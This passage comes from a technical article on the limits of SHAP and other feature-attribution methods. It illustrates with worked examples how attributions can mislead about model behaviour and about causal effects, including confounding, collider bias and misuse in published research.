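A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often an attribution has the wrong sign in one very simple family of models, f = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, and for suitable backgrounds, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For instance, with n = 2 and background values of −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ if a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens in 31% of draws. These percentages are not error rates for real models, whose parameters are trained rather than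 drawn at random.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested attributions on real data. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Average test accuracy on the tabular data was 100% for the origin of wines, 80% for credit approval, 99% for chess outcomes and 85% for proteins in *E. coli*. For the fifth tabular dataset, the network predicts a number, the age of abalone, and the mean squared error was 4.5. Average test accuracy on the images was 99% for MNIST, 90% for Fashion-MNIST and 80% for CIFAR-10.

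For each network, they picked 20 test cases and compared the attributions with the network's behavior. To measure that behavior, they made 20 copies of a case, moved one feature up or down by up to a tenth of its range, and ran the network on them. In the recourse task, if a feature's attribution exceeded a threshold, the test predicted that raising the feature would raise the output. In the spurious-feature task, the test used the size of the attribution to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning more sensitive than in 80% of comparisons. They ran each test with 40 thresholds and plotted true positives against false positives.

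SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on only some of the tabular tasks. All the methods were near chance on images.

The recourse result needs careful interpretation because SHAP can do badly on the test even when the model is simple. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average, so a feature with a positive weight gets a negative attribution whenever its value is below average. The experiment treats the sign of the attribution as the direction of the feature's effect, which is wrong in all those cases. Someone who knows the average can instead divide the attribution by the difference and recover the weight.

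The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. On the tabular data, a zero baseline was the average of the data, and it generally did worse than a baseline at each feature's minimum, which no case can be below. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that published applications use attributions in the same way as their test, so the experiment is relevant to practice. But it does not show that an informed reader would do as badly with tabular data. The image results are stronger evidence because Integrated Gradients was still near chance with a black baseline, which avoids the problem with signs since pixel values start at zero.

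Anyone who can run the model can do better by entering the changed values and looking at the output. The loan applicant's two questions take one evaluation each. The number of evaluations needed rises quickly if the question concerns many features at once. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark that covers ten pixels and ask whether small changes to those pixels can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's steepness is limited, about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of the models whose output can move that much, without false alarms.

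### What an explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation narrows down the possible models, a broader question than whether attributions reveal a direction or an effect. They start with a class of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction for the case rules out every model in the class that would have given a different prediction. The explanation then rules out every remaining model whose explanation would have been different. The explanation is informative if the set of models left is less complex than the set left by the prediction alone.

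They measure complexity by how well a set of functions F can fit random labels, a quantity known as Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E[ sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random cases, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the supremum (in effect, the maximum) is over all functions g in F. The value is high if F contains a good fit for almost any set of labels. If an explanation leaves this value unchanged, the models it doesn't rule out can fit arbitrary outputs on other cases just as well as before.

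An attribution is informative about other inputs only if it rules out more than a few possible models. For a linear model, the prediction and gradient at one input determine the whole function. A decision tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at that input, and the remaining trees can behave in almost any way elsewhere. An "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction is also uninformative, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model.

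The results for the main methods depend on the class of models:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Linear functions; functions with limited gradients that change slowly |
| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor (a rule under which most cases get the same label) | Decision trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Decision trees of limited depth; trees of any depth, if the rule has no exceptions |
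| Counterfactual (any case with a different label) | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth; functions of limited steepness, if the output at the counterfactual is known |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The nearest counterfactual does well because every case closer to the original must have the same label as the original. But practical software searches for some nearby case with a different label, which may not be the nearest, so it cannot guarantee this.

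SHAP may be no safer than a gradient for judging other inputs, even though it uses outputs from across the data. Its values for one case depend only on the base value and on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that case. If the features are continuous, a random new case almost certainly shares none. A deep enough tree can put each new case in a separate tiny region and give it any output without changing the SHAP values.

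The failure for additive models is more surprising, since SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in those models. However, it does so only at the feature's value in the input being explained. If the function for age can jump arbitrarily, the reader can't infer its value at 44 from its value at 43.

The positive results are weaker than they may sound, because an explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity by any amount. For trees of limited depth, the proof uses only the fact that the SHAP values reveal the base value. A waterfall chart already displays the base value, so the proof does not establish that how SHAP divides credit among the features adds any information.

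Günther and colleagues discuss the objection that a local explanation is meant to account for only one decision and should not be judged by what it reveals about others. They answer that all practical methods compute their explanations from the model's outputs for other inputs, so the explanation and those outputs must constrain each other. A SHAP value can indeed account correctly for one prediction without being a guide to others, but an applicant who reads her chart for advice wants to know what the model would predict for a different input.

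### Age and heart disease

The doctor who compared heart patients of 43 and 53 comes from the 2026 paper on explanation cards by Günther and colleagues. The younger patient's SHAP value for age is −0.22, in the units of the model's raw score. The doctor might draw three conclusions, which they name stability, extrapolation and monotonicity:

- Stability: similar patients of a similar age have similar SHAP values for age.
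- Extrapolation: the older patient's SHAP value is higher, so the younger one's predicted risk would rise if he were older.
- Monotonicity: SHAP values rise with age in the dependence plot, so the predicted risk rises with age.

SHAP values were roughly stable for a model with 100 boosted trees of depth 3, where most patients aged around 43 had values between −0.3 and −0.1. They were not stable for a random forest of 100 trees with unlimited depth. Among one patient and his 50 nearest neighbours, Günther and colleagues found both positive and negative values, even for people of nearly the same age. They also explain that stable SHAP values require a stable model because the values and the base value add up to the prediction. If none of them changes much between two patients, the prediction can't change much either.

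Extrapolation and monotonicity can fail even when the SHAP values are stable. In another group of 50 neighbours, the boosted model's SHAP values for age rose with age. But when Günther and colleagues raised one patient's age and kept his other features fixed, his predicted risk fell.

A change in age can also change the SHAP values of other features, and the dependence plot for age doesn't show those changes. Among patients with exercise-induced angina (chest pain on exertion), the SHAP value for angina varied between about 0.3 and 0.5, so it depended on something other than angina. Günther and colleagues suggest that age could be involved, for example if the model treats angina as a risk only at certain ages.

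In a small invented model, a patient is either younger or older and either has angina or doesn't. The four combinations are equally common in the background data, so the base value is 42.5.

| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value, age | SHAP value, angina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no angina | 10 | −12.5 | −20 |
| Older, no angina | 45 | +12.5 | −10 |
| Younger, angina | 60 | −2.5 | +20 |
| Older, angina | 55 | +2.5 | +10 |

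In the dependence plot for age, both older patients have SHAP values above zero and both younger ones have values below it. The plot therefore rises with age, even among just the patients with angina. But if the younger patient with angina were older, his risk would fall from 60 to 55. His SHAP value for age would go up by 5, while his value for angina would go down by 10.

### Are these only worst cases?

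A defender of SHAP could reply, with some justification, that these results concern functions nobody would train and that real models are often simpler. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem establishes what an attribution guarantees when the reader knows little about the model, but it doesn't measure how often real attributions mislead. They also suspect that gradients did better on tables than on images because networks trained on tables can be quite simple.

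If a model is additive, its dependence plot shows how changing a feature changes the prediction, as readers expect. Günther and colleagues trained an additive model on the heart data with 300 trees of depth 1. Each tree could use only one feature, so there were no interactions. The SHAP values for age lay on a single curve, and the difference between two points on it was exactly how much the prediction changed when a patient's age changed between those two values.

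Even when a model has no interactions, the reader needs two SHAP values to work out how changing a feature would change the prediction. Without its interaction, the loan model is f = 10 + 20a + 10b, and a low income has a SHAP value of +10. Removing the low income changes that SHAP value to −10 and lowers the prediction by 20, the difference between the two values.

A model that is not additive overall may still be nearly additive among similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose that, within a group of patients, each feature almost determines its own SHAP value, leaving unexplained variance of at most ε on average. Then an additive model fits the predictions for that group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features, the bound is 100ε, so ε must be very small for the guarantee to be useful.

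The reply doesn't justify reading the chart alone, because the chart doesn't show whether the model is additive. The loan model has only two features and one interaction, yet its SHAP values understate the effect of each change by more than half. The heart example also used a common type of model, boosted trees. The same boosted model produced a misleading plot for one patient and a roughly correct one for another, so even checking the first patient's plot would not show whether the second's was reliable.

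It is also not enough for an explanation to be informative in the formal sense. The boosted model's 100 trees of depth 3 are equivalent to a single tree with a depth of at most 300, so the model belongs to a class for which SHAP is informative, but the doctor's conclusion about age was still wrong. She needs evidence that the model is close to additive near her patient, which is the kind of information that Günther and colleagues want explanation cards to supply.

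### From many cases to a global summary

Plotting many attributions in one chart can reveal some problems, such as similar patients having very different SHAP values. Interactions between features are easier to miss. In a beeswarm plot of the invented heart model, the age row would show every older patient to the right of zero and every younger one to the left. A reader would conclude that older age raises the predicted risk, but it lowers the predicted risk for the half of patients who have angina.

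Analysts also use global summaries to decide which features to drop. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that a small average absolute SHAP value does not guarantee that a feature has no effect on the model, because the average covers only cases that occur in the data, and the feature's contributions can cancel out in all of them.

Two features that are always equal are enough for an example. Suppose that half the cases are (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1), and that the model has these outputs:

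f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 1) = 1, f(1, 0) = 5, f(0, 1) = 6

For (1, 1), interventional SHAP assigns the first feature +2.5 if it is added first and −2.5 if it is added second, which average to 0. The same happens for (0, 0), so the feature's mean absolute SHAP value is zero. But if an analyst drops the feature by always entering 0, the prediction for (1, 1) changes from 1 to 6.

The paper's remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the averages also cover combinations missing from the original data. In the example, shuffling makes all four combinations about equally common, and the first feature's mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 1.25. The paper proves that a small average after shuffling does justify dropping the feature. The result also holds for Kernel SHAP, even when its estimates of the true SHAP values are inaccurate.

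### A different population

Suppose the bank uses the same loan model at a new branch, where 95% of applicants have a low income and half have missed a payment, independently of income. At the original branch, the mean absolute SHAP value was 17.5 for income and 12.5 for the payment record. If the bank recomputes the values with the new applicants as the background, the value for income falls to 3.3 and the value for the payment record rises to 19.3.

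The ranking has reversed, although the model is the same. Income now has a low average attribution because nearly everyone at the new branch has the same income, not because the model has stopped using it. An applicant there with a good income still gets a prediction 20 or 50 points lower than one with the same payment record and a low income. Keeping the old background would avoid the reversal, but the chart would then compare the new applicants with people at another branch.

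Pooled data can hide such differences. Günther and colleagues used heart disease data from several hospitals and left out the column naming the hospital because it was not a medical feature. That is a reasonable way to train a model, but a dependence plot for the pooled patients does not show whether the same pattern holds at each hospital, or would hold at a new one with older or sicker patients.

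A new population may also contain combinations of features that never occurred in the old one. The models f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂) from the copied-feature example agree on every old case, but for a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 they predict 1 and 11. Conditional SHAP doesn't reveal this difference, because it gives both models the same attributions for the old cases. Interventional SHAP gives them different attributions, but an analyst who sees only those for g, 3 and −2.5, could not work out g's prediction for the new case from them.

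## Does a high attribution mean that the feature causes the outcome?

The loan applicant's missed payment has a SHAP value of 16.25. If a clerk deleted the missed payment from her record, the model's output would fall from 70 to 30, but she would be no more likely to repay the loan. The SHAP value describes how the missed payment influences the model's output, not whether missed payments make people default. Losing a job may cause someone both to miss a payment and later to default, in which case preventing the missed payment would do little to prevent the default.

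People who want to act on an attribution usually need to know how the feature affects borrowers, patients or customers. A SHAP value can differ from that effect in size or even in sign.

### Changing an input and changing the world

In causal inference, do(X = x) denotes an intervention that sets X to x regardless of X's usual causes. This differs from observing that X = x. Storms are more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down does not make a storm more likely.

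Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used this distinction to defend interventional SHAP. They treat the features of a person and the numbers entered into the model as separate variables. The entered numbers are the only causes of the output, and changing one of them leaves the others as they were. The average that interventional SHAP uses is therefore the result of an intervention on the model's inputs:

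v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Sarpong and Commey likewise describe it as a hard intervention. No hidden common cause can distort it, because only the inputs affect the output and the analyst can run the model on any input. Interventional SHAP values are causal in this sense, since each one averages how much the model's output changes when the analyst enters the applicant's value.

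The real outcome, Y, does not appear in this formula. Y is used only in training, which makes f(x) approximate E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among people observed to have the features x. A lender or doctor who wants to change the outcome needs to know E[Y | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ)], the average outcome if everyone's feature i were set to xᵢ. These two averages can differ even if the model is as accurate as the data allow and the SHAP values are exact.

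### Confounding

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn about confounders in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product, so they knew the true effect of every feature, and trained an XGBoost model on eight features to predict who would renew. The three features with the highest average attributions were the customer's discount, the advertising money spent on the customer, and the number of bugs the customer had reported. All three attributions would mislead a manager who wanted more renewals.

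| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts go with lower predictions | Small increase |
| Ad spending | More spending goes with higher predictions | None |
| Bugs reported | More reports go with higher predictions | None from reporting; encountering bugs lowers renewal |
| Sales calls | More calls go with higher predictions | Larger increase than the SHAP values suggest |
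| Regional economy | A better economy goes with higher predictions | Increase, which the SHAP values match well |

The patterns for discounts and bugs come from how much each customer needs the product, which the company does not measure. Customers who need it tend to renew. They also use it more, so they run into more bugs and are more likely to report them. Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested.

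A hidden variable can give a feature's attribution the opposite sign from its causal effect. Let n be a customer's need for the product, x the discount and y the inclination to renew, all measured as differences from their averages. Suppose x = −n + e and y = 3n + x, where n and e are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. An extra unit of discount then raises y by 1. But among customers with a discount of x, need averages −x/2, so y averages −3x/2 + x = −x/2. A model given only the discount will learn f = −x/2, the best prediction it can make from that input. If a customer's discount is one unit above average, its SHAP value is −0.5, which correctly describes the model even though the extra unit of discount raises y by 1.

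The SHAP values for ad spending are misleading even though the company measures its confounders. Monthly usage and recent upgrades affect both ad spending and renewal. XGBoost favours simple models, and ad spending summarises the other two features, so the model uses it in their place. The SHAP values for sales calls understate their effect because the calls lead to further interactions with the customer, which also encourage renewal, and the model assigns most of the shared effect to those interactions. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect. The SHAP values for the economy were not misleading because the economy is unrelated to the other causes of renewal, measured or unmeasured.

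The model is sound as a forecast, and a finance department could use it to estimate next year's revenue. Using it to choose what to change is dangerous. The company would not add bugs to win renewals, but it might buy more advertising, which sounds like a sensible way to keep customers. Dillon and colleagues note that the company might learn of its mistake only after spending the money.

### Suppression

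A feature can receive a large attribution even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and records the weight of the clothes separately. Let y be a patient's body weight and d the weight of the clothes, both in kilograms above or below average, and suppose the two are unrelated. The features are the scale reading, x₁ = y + d, and the clothes weight, x₂ = d. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers body weight exactly.

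For a patient with y = 3 and d = 2, the inputs are 5 and 2 and the prediction is 3. The model is linear and all the averages are 0, so the SHAP values are 5 and −2. The −2 is correct for the model, because a higher entry for clothes lowers the output if the reading on the scales stays the same. But heavier clothes do not make a patient lighter, and in reality they would also raise the reading on the scales, so the prediction would not change. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor, because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

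Conditional SHAP does not remove the problem. If y and d are normally distributed with equal variance, it gives 2.75 to the scales and 0.25 to the clothes. The weight of the clothes contributes nothing if it is added first, because it carries no information about body weight. If the scales' reading of 5 is added first, the expected body weight is 2.5, and adding the clothes' weight of 2 raises it to 3. The clothes get the average of these two contributions, 0 and 0.5.

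### Collider bias

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) traces such attributions to collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, like the reading on the scales. The causes may be unrelated in the whole population but become related among cases with the same value of the collider. Among patients with a reading of 5, those with heavier clothes must have lighter bodies.

In their main example, a doctor measures the blood glucose of a patient who has ignored an instruction not to eat breakfast. The simulated glucose value is

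G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast (60 on average, with a standard deviation of 25), Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. But if a patient's glucose is 130 and her carbohydrate intake was only 30, the probability that she has diabetes is about 97%, because such a small breakfast cannot account for the reading. With an intake of 60 it would be about 21%.

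Martin and Haufe apply the conditional form of Shapley's rule to the probability of diabetes. For the patient with the small breakfast, the prediction of 97% is 82 percentage points above the base value of 15%. Glucose gets about 42 of those points and breakfast about 40. Across many patients, high carbohydrate intake is associated with negative Shapley values, so a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

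Their cc-Shapley values (for "causal context") change how the other features enter the calculation. When the method evaluates feature Xⱼ with the features in S already present, it treats those features as set by an intervention instead of observed:

I(Xⱼ) = E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

It then averages over the possible sets with Shapley's weights. If someone sets a patient's glucose to 130, the value no longer reflects breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes and gets 0. Glucose keeps its 42 points, because breakfast has no causes in this example and setting breakfast is the same as observing it. The other 40 points go to neither feature, so the values no longer add up to the prediction minus the base value.

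Even a cc-Shapley value does not measure a feature's effect on the outcome. Glucose gets 42 points although diabetes raises glucose and not the reverse, so a doctor could not conclude that lowering glucose would remove the disease. Martin and Haufe accept this deliberately, because if the method intervened on every feature, glucose would also get 0 and the chart would not show that the test is useful for diagnosis.

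The same bias can give a real risk factor the wrong sign. In a second simulation, the features are body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and average blood sugar. High BMI on its own is associated with more diabetes, yet the conditional Shapley values for BMI are mostly negative in people with a high BMI. BMI and diabetes both raise the two sugar measurements, so when a reading is high, a high BMI partly accounts for it and makes diabetes less likely. The calculation gives BMI on its own a weight of only one third, and the terms that include the sugar measurements outweigh it. The cc-Shapley values restore the expected sign. Martin and Haufe also tested measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations researchers had already mapped. For a protein called PKC, the conditional values were mixed or negative, while the cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association that PKC has on its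 own. The protein evidence depends on the accuracy of the causal map, however, because the dataset contains no independent record of the correct attributions.

Researchers can introduce collider bias simply by choosing which patients to study. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated patients admitted to hospital with suspected kidney disease. They trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 of them, using smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. The model was well calibrated, and in new patients it gave the higher risk to the one with the disease in 80% of pairs in which only one had it. Its SHAP values nevertheless misrepresented the causes of the disease in three different ways:

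- Older patients had lower predicted risks, although age raises the risk of kidney disease in the simulation. Age and kidney disease both lead to hospital admission, so among admitted patients the younger ones are more likely to have the disease.
- Insulin had the largest attributions but no effect on the disease. Diabetes causes both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions, and the model had no record of diabetes.
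- Smoking had the smallest attributions although it causes kidney disease. It does so by causing hypertension, and once the model knows about hypertension, smoking adds little to the prediction.

A doctor who acted on the chart might take patients off insulin, which would harm them without protecting their kidneys. Carriero and colleagues point out that a transparent model would not help. The coefficients of an ordinary regression have the same problem, and the assumptions needed to interpret them causally typically hold for at most one variable in a model.

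### How common is the error?

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how business researchers use attributions in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They started with more than 700 papers citing SHAP or LIME and collected the 150 that used one of the methods to explain a model. Sixty-three of the 150 (42%) clearly drew conclusions about the data and not just about the model. Another 15% were ambiguously worded. Leading journals do not seem to have screened out such claims, since they published about three quarters of the 63 papers and roughly the same share of all 150.

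Some authors interpreted the sign of an attribution as the direction of a feature's effect on the outcome. Others ranked features by their importance to the outcome or picked out the few that mattered most. One paper claimed that SHAP had revealed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. Another recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

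The 42% figure from Ragodos and colleagues measures how often authors relied on attributions for conclusions about the data, in a sample limited to business research. It does not count false causal claims. Ragodos and colleagues looked for claims about marginal effects, or how the outcome varies with a feature, which can be purely descriptive. They also did not check whether each paper's conclusion was wrong.

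To test whether attributions can support such conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues compared them with known effects in simulated data, using three measures:

- Directionality is the share of cases in which a feature's attribution has the same sign as its true effect. If the true effect is close to zero, the attribution counts as correct when it is small relative to the largest one.
- Concordance is the rank correlation between the attributions and the true effects. It is 1 − 6Σr² / (D(D² − 1)), where D is the number of features and r is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1.
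- Relevance is the share of the k largest true effects that are also among the k largest attributions.

Their first simulation had 5,000 loan applicants with ten features each. A linear formula with a little noise decided who was approved, and a neural network learned to predict the decisions with 86% accuracy. For one approved applicant, SHAP gave marriage the most negative value, although being married slightly raised the chance of approval in the formula. It ranked his lack of late payments first, but the most important feature in the formula was credit score. Over 100 applicants, SHAP did no better than random numbers on directionality and concordance. LIME did better than SHAP on all three measures.

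They then generated 100 datasets with between 3 and 100 features. The conditions were close to ideal, since the features were independent, the true rule was linear and there was no noise. The models' test accuracy was between 82% and 99%. With more than 20 features, SHAP still got the sign right less than half the time on average, and LIME generally got it right close to half the time.

Much of this failure comes from how SHAP values are calculated rather than from the models. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value has the opposite sign to its weight whenever the case's value for that feature is below average, as in Bilodeau and colleagues' recourse test. Even a perfect model would therefore fail on directionality, although a dependence plot for the same model would show the right direction. The result still counts against authors who interpret the sign of a single attribution as an effect,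 and Ragodos and colleagues quote several who did.

Their main fix for SHAP is to divide each value by the feature's difference from its average. In the loan simulation, this raised mean concordance from near 0 to about 0.6, although directionality got worse for marriage and for having a cosigner, two features that were related in the data. More accurate models and independent features also improved the results. So did a network with two hidden nodes instead of 100, which had almost the same predictive performance. For LIME, using more samples and a wider neighbourhood helped, as did averaging over 100 runs or ten different networks. Averaging SHAP and LIME together did not help.

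On real home-loan data, the recommended procedure brought both methods' results closer to the coefficients of a published logistic regression. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the regression was itself fitted to observational data and may be confounded.

None of these fixes addresses confounding. In the discount calculation, dividing the SHAP value of −0.5 by the difference of 1 gives −0.5, which is the model's slope, but the true effect is +1.

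### Advice in clinical papers

Komatsu (2026), a cardiologist in Osaka, writes in his review *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* that SHAP values reflect contributions within a model and do not imply causal relationships. He recommends using them to generate hypotheses. He also advises researchers to repeat the analysis with several models, compute confidence intervals for feature importance by resampling the data, and validate their findings on independent datasets.

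Those checks can expose a result that depends on chance or on one algorithm, but a confounded result may pass all of them, because they only test whether an association is stable. In the kidney simulation, insulin strongly predicts disease because it stands in for diabetes. Other accurate models would probably rely on it too, as would models trained on resampled data or at another hospital that didn't record diabetes. The reversed effect of age would also persist as long as the new data came only from hospital patients.

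A study of fertility treatment illustrates the step from prediction to advice. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, used 7,773 egg retrieval cycles at a hospital in Nanning, China, to predict whether a cycle would eventually lead to a live birth. They describe the SHAP results as clinically actionable. The features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values were the woman's age (0.494), embryo quality (0.451), whether the embryos were transferred fresh or frozen (0.329), and the cycle number (0.292).

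Age helps predict a patient's outcome, but doctors can't change it. They can choose between a fresh and a frozen transfer, so readers are most likely to take the attribution for transfer type as advice. Yet clinics often freeze all the embryos of women who produce many eggs, to avoid complications from overstimulated ovaries, and these women tend to have better prospects regardless of transfer type. The model's eight features don't include the number of eggs retrieved, so some of the attribution for transfer type could reflect which women receive each treatment. The cycle number raises a similar doubt, since many women reach a fourth cycle because the first three failed.

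The number of embryos transferred, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.143, is even harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues' five embryo-quality grades already specify this number. Grades 1 and 3 are always single transfers, and grades 2, 4 and 5 are always double. The separate feature adds no information, so how the model and SHAP divide credit between the two features is partly arbitrary. A doctor can't use the value of 0.143 to estimate the effect of transferring a second embryo.

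### Estimating an effect directly

Someone who wants to know the effect of one feature can estimate it without using attributions. Dillon and colleagues demonstrate double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature of interest, x, from its possible confounders, w.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome, y, from the same confounders.
3. Find the slope θ that best predicts the remaining variation in y from the remaining variation in x.

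In symbols, the last step fits

y − E[y | w] = θ (x − E[x | w]) + error

In the discount calculation, suppose the company could measure need and used it as w. The part of the discount that need does not predict is e. The part of y that need does not predict is also e, so θ = 1, which is the true effect.

On the simulated customers, the method correctly found no evidence that ad spending affects renewal (p = 0.85). But it wrongly estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because the data did not include customers' need for the product, and even a more sophisticated estimator does not correct for a confounder that was not measured.

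The analyst also has to decide which features to adjust for. Adjusting for interactions with the customer would hide part of the effect of sales calls, because the calls work partly through them. Dillon and colleagues suggest that adjusting is generally safer when the analyst is in doubt, since leaving out a confounder tends to create effects that do not exist. Colliders are an exception. In the breakfast example, breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but adjusting for glucose makes them appear related. The analyst can distinguish a confounder from a collider only by knowing what causes what.

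When important confounders are unmeasured, an experiment is the most reliable solution. The company could assign discounts at random, so that they no longer depend on need. If it cannot do that, it may be able to use partial randomness. For example, it could email a random group of customers to encourage them to try a product feature, then compare them with the other customers to estimate the effect of using it.

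### Causal versions of Shapley values

Other researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the attributions. The copied-feature example shows how their methods differ. Here, the model uses hypertension and ignores its copy, smoking, so the patients who smoke are exactly those who have hypertension. For a patient with both, there is again 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| Method | Causal assumption | Hypertension | Smoking |
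|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | None about the world | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | None about the world | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Smoking causes hypertension | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Hypertension causes smoking | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | Smoking causes hypertension | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal Shapley values | Hypertension causes smoking | 0.5 | 0 |

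Asymmetric Shapley values average only over the orders in which causes join before their effects. If smoking causes hypertension, smoking always joins first and gets all the credit. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, keep all the orders but treat the present features as set by an intervention. Making someone smoke would give her hypertension if smoking causes hypertension, but not if hypertension causes smoking.

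The model and the data are the same in every row, so neither can show which causal assumption is correct. That knowledge has to come from elsewhere. According to *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), causal Shapley values require a complete causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, while asymmetric values can work with partial knowledge. Both methods also divide the model's prediction among its features, so if the model has wrongly learned that discounts reduce renewals, neither method will correct the error.

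Ng and colleagues try to infer the graph from the data. Their method, Causal SHAP, uses an algorithm called PC to test which features are statistically independent, and works out as many of the arrows as it can. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each causal connection. Causal SHAP then multiplies each feature's contributions by that feature's share of the estimated effects on the outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the base value.

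One test of Causal SHAP used simulated data in which smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and make people drink more coffee, while coffee has no effect on cancer. Kernel SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95 and smoking 3.24, while Causal SHAP gave coffee 0 and smoking 5.35. The zero correctly reflects coffee's lack of effect on cancer, but Causal SHAP gives 0 to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, however heavily the model relies on it. If the model uses coffee, entering a different number of cups would change the prediction, and an auditor could not see this from the Causal SHAP chart.

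The results on real data are much less impressive. Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of attribution and measured how well it separated patients with a condition from those without. On irritable bowel syndrome data, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and a conditional form of SHAP scored 0.8589. On colorectal cancer data, Causal SHAP scored 0.6271 and Kernel SHAP 0.6263. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. Besides, the test measures how well features predict the condition, so even a large gain would not have shown that the attributions were causally correct.

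The PC algorithm also assumes that no hidden variable influences the data. The retention example breaks this assumption, because need for the product affects discounts, bug reports and renewals but is not recorded.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values have a similar drawback. They need a valid causal graph, which often requires expert knowledge, and they assume no hidden confounders. An algorithm can recover the graph in special cases, such as linear relationships with non-Gaussian noise. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it fits two models for each combination of a feature and a set of other features. With eight features, there are 1,024 such combinations.

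### Using attributions to propose hypotheses

Ragodos and colleagues recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that predicted restaurant survival, then estimated the effects of those features with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. SHAP narrowed down which features to investigate, but the evidence for any effect came from the causal forests.

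A surprising attribution can be especially useful for finding a missing variable. In the retention example, the negative pattern for discounts leads the analysts to ask colleagues, who explain that sales staff give the largest discounts to the customers least interested in the product. The missing variable is therefore customers' interest in the product, and the company could test the effect of discounts by assigning them at random.

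A low attribution, however, is a poor reason to drop a hypothesis. Anyone who followed up only the features with the highest attributions in the kidney simulation would have investigated insulin and ignored smoking.

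## Do the people who read attributions understand them?

Ragodos and colleagues reviewed papers by business researchers who had chosen to use SHAP or LIME themselves. Most other people who read attributions, such as loan officers, doctors and applicants, receive a finished chart for a model they did not build. How well they seem to understand the chart depends heavily on how researchers measure understanding.

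### Measures of understanding

The easiest method is self-report, in which participants rate their own understanding on a scale. Researchers can also ask questions about the chart, such as which feature contributed most, or ask participants to predict what the model will do with a new case. Some recent studies add questions that nobody could answer from the chart, and count "cannot tell" as the correct response. For the loan applicant with a low income and a missed payment, the questions might be:

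| Measure | Example question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How well do you understand the model, from 1 to 7? | None |
| Reading the chart | Which feature raised her predicted risk most? | Low income |
| Predicting the model | What would the model predict if she had a good income? | 20% |
| Recognising limits | Does the chart tell you what the model would predict then? | No |

A reader could rate her understanding at 6, correctly name low income, and then subtract the SHAP value to predict 48.75% for a better-paid applicant.

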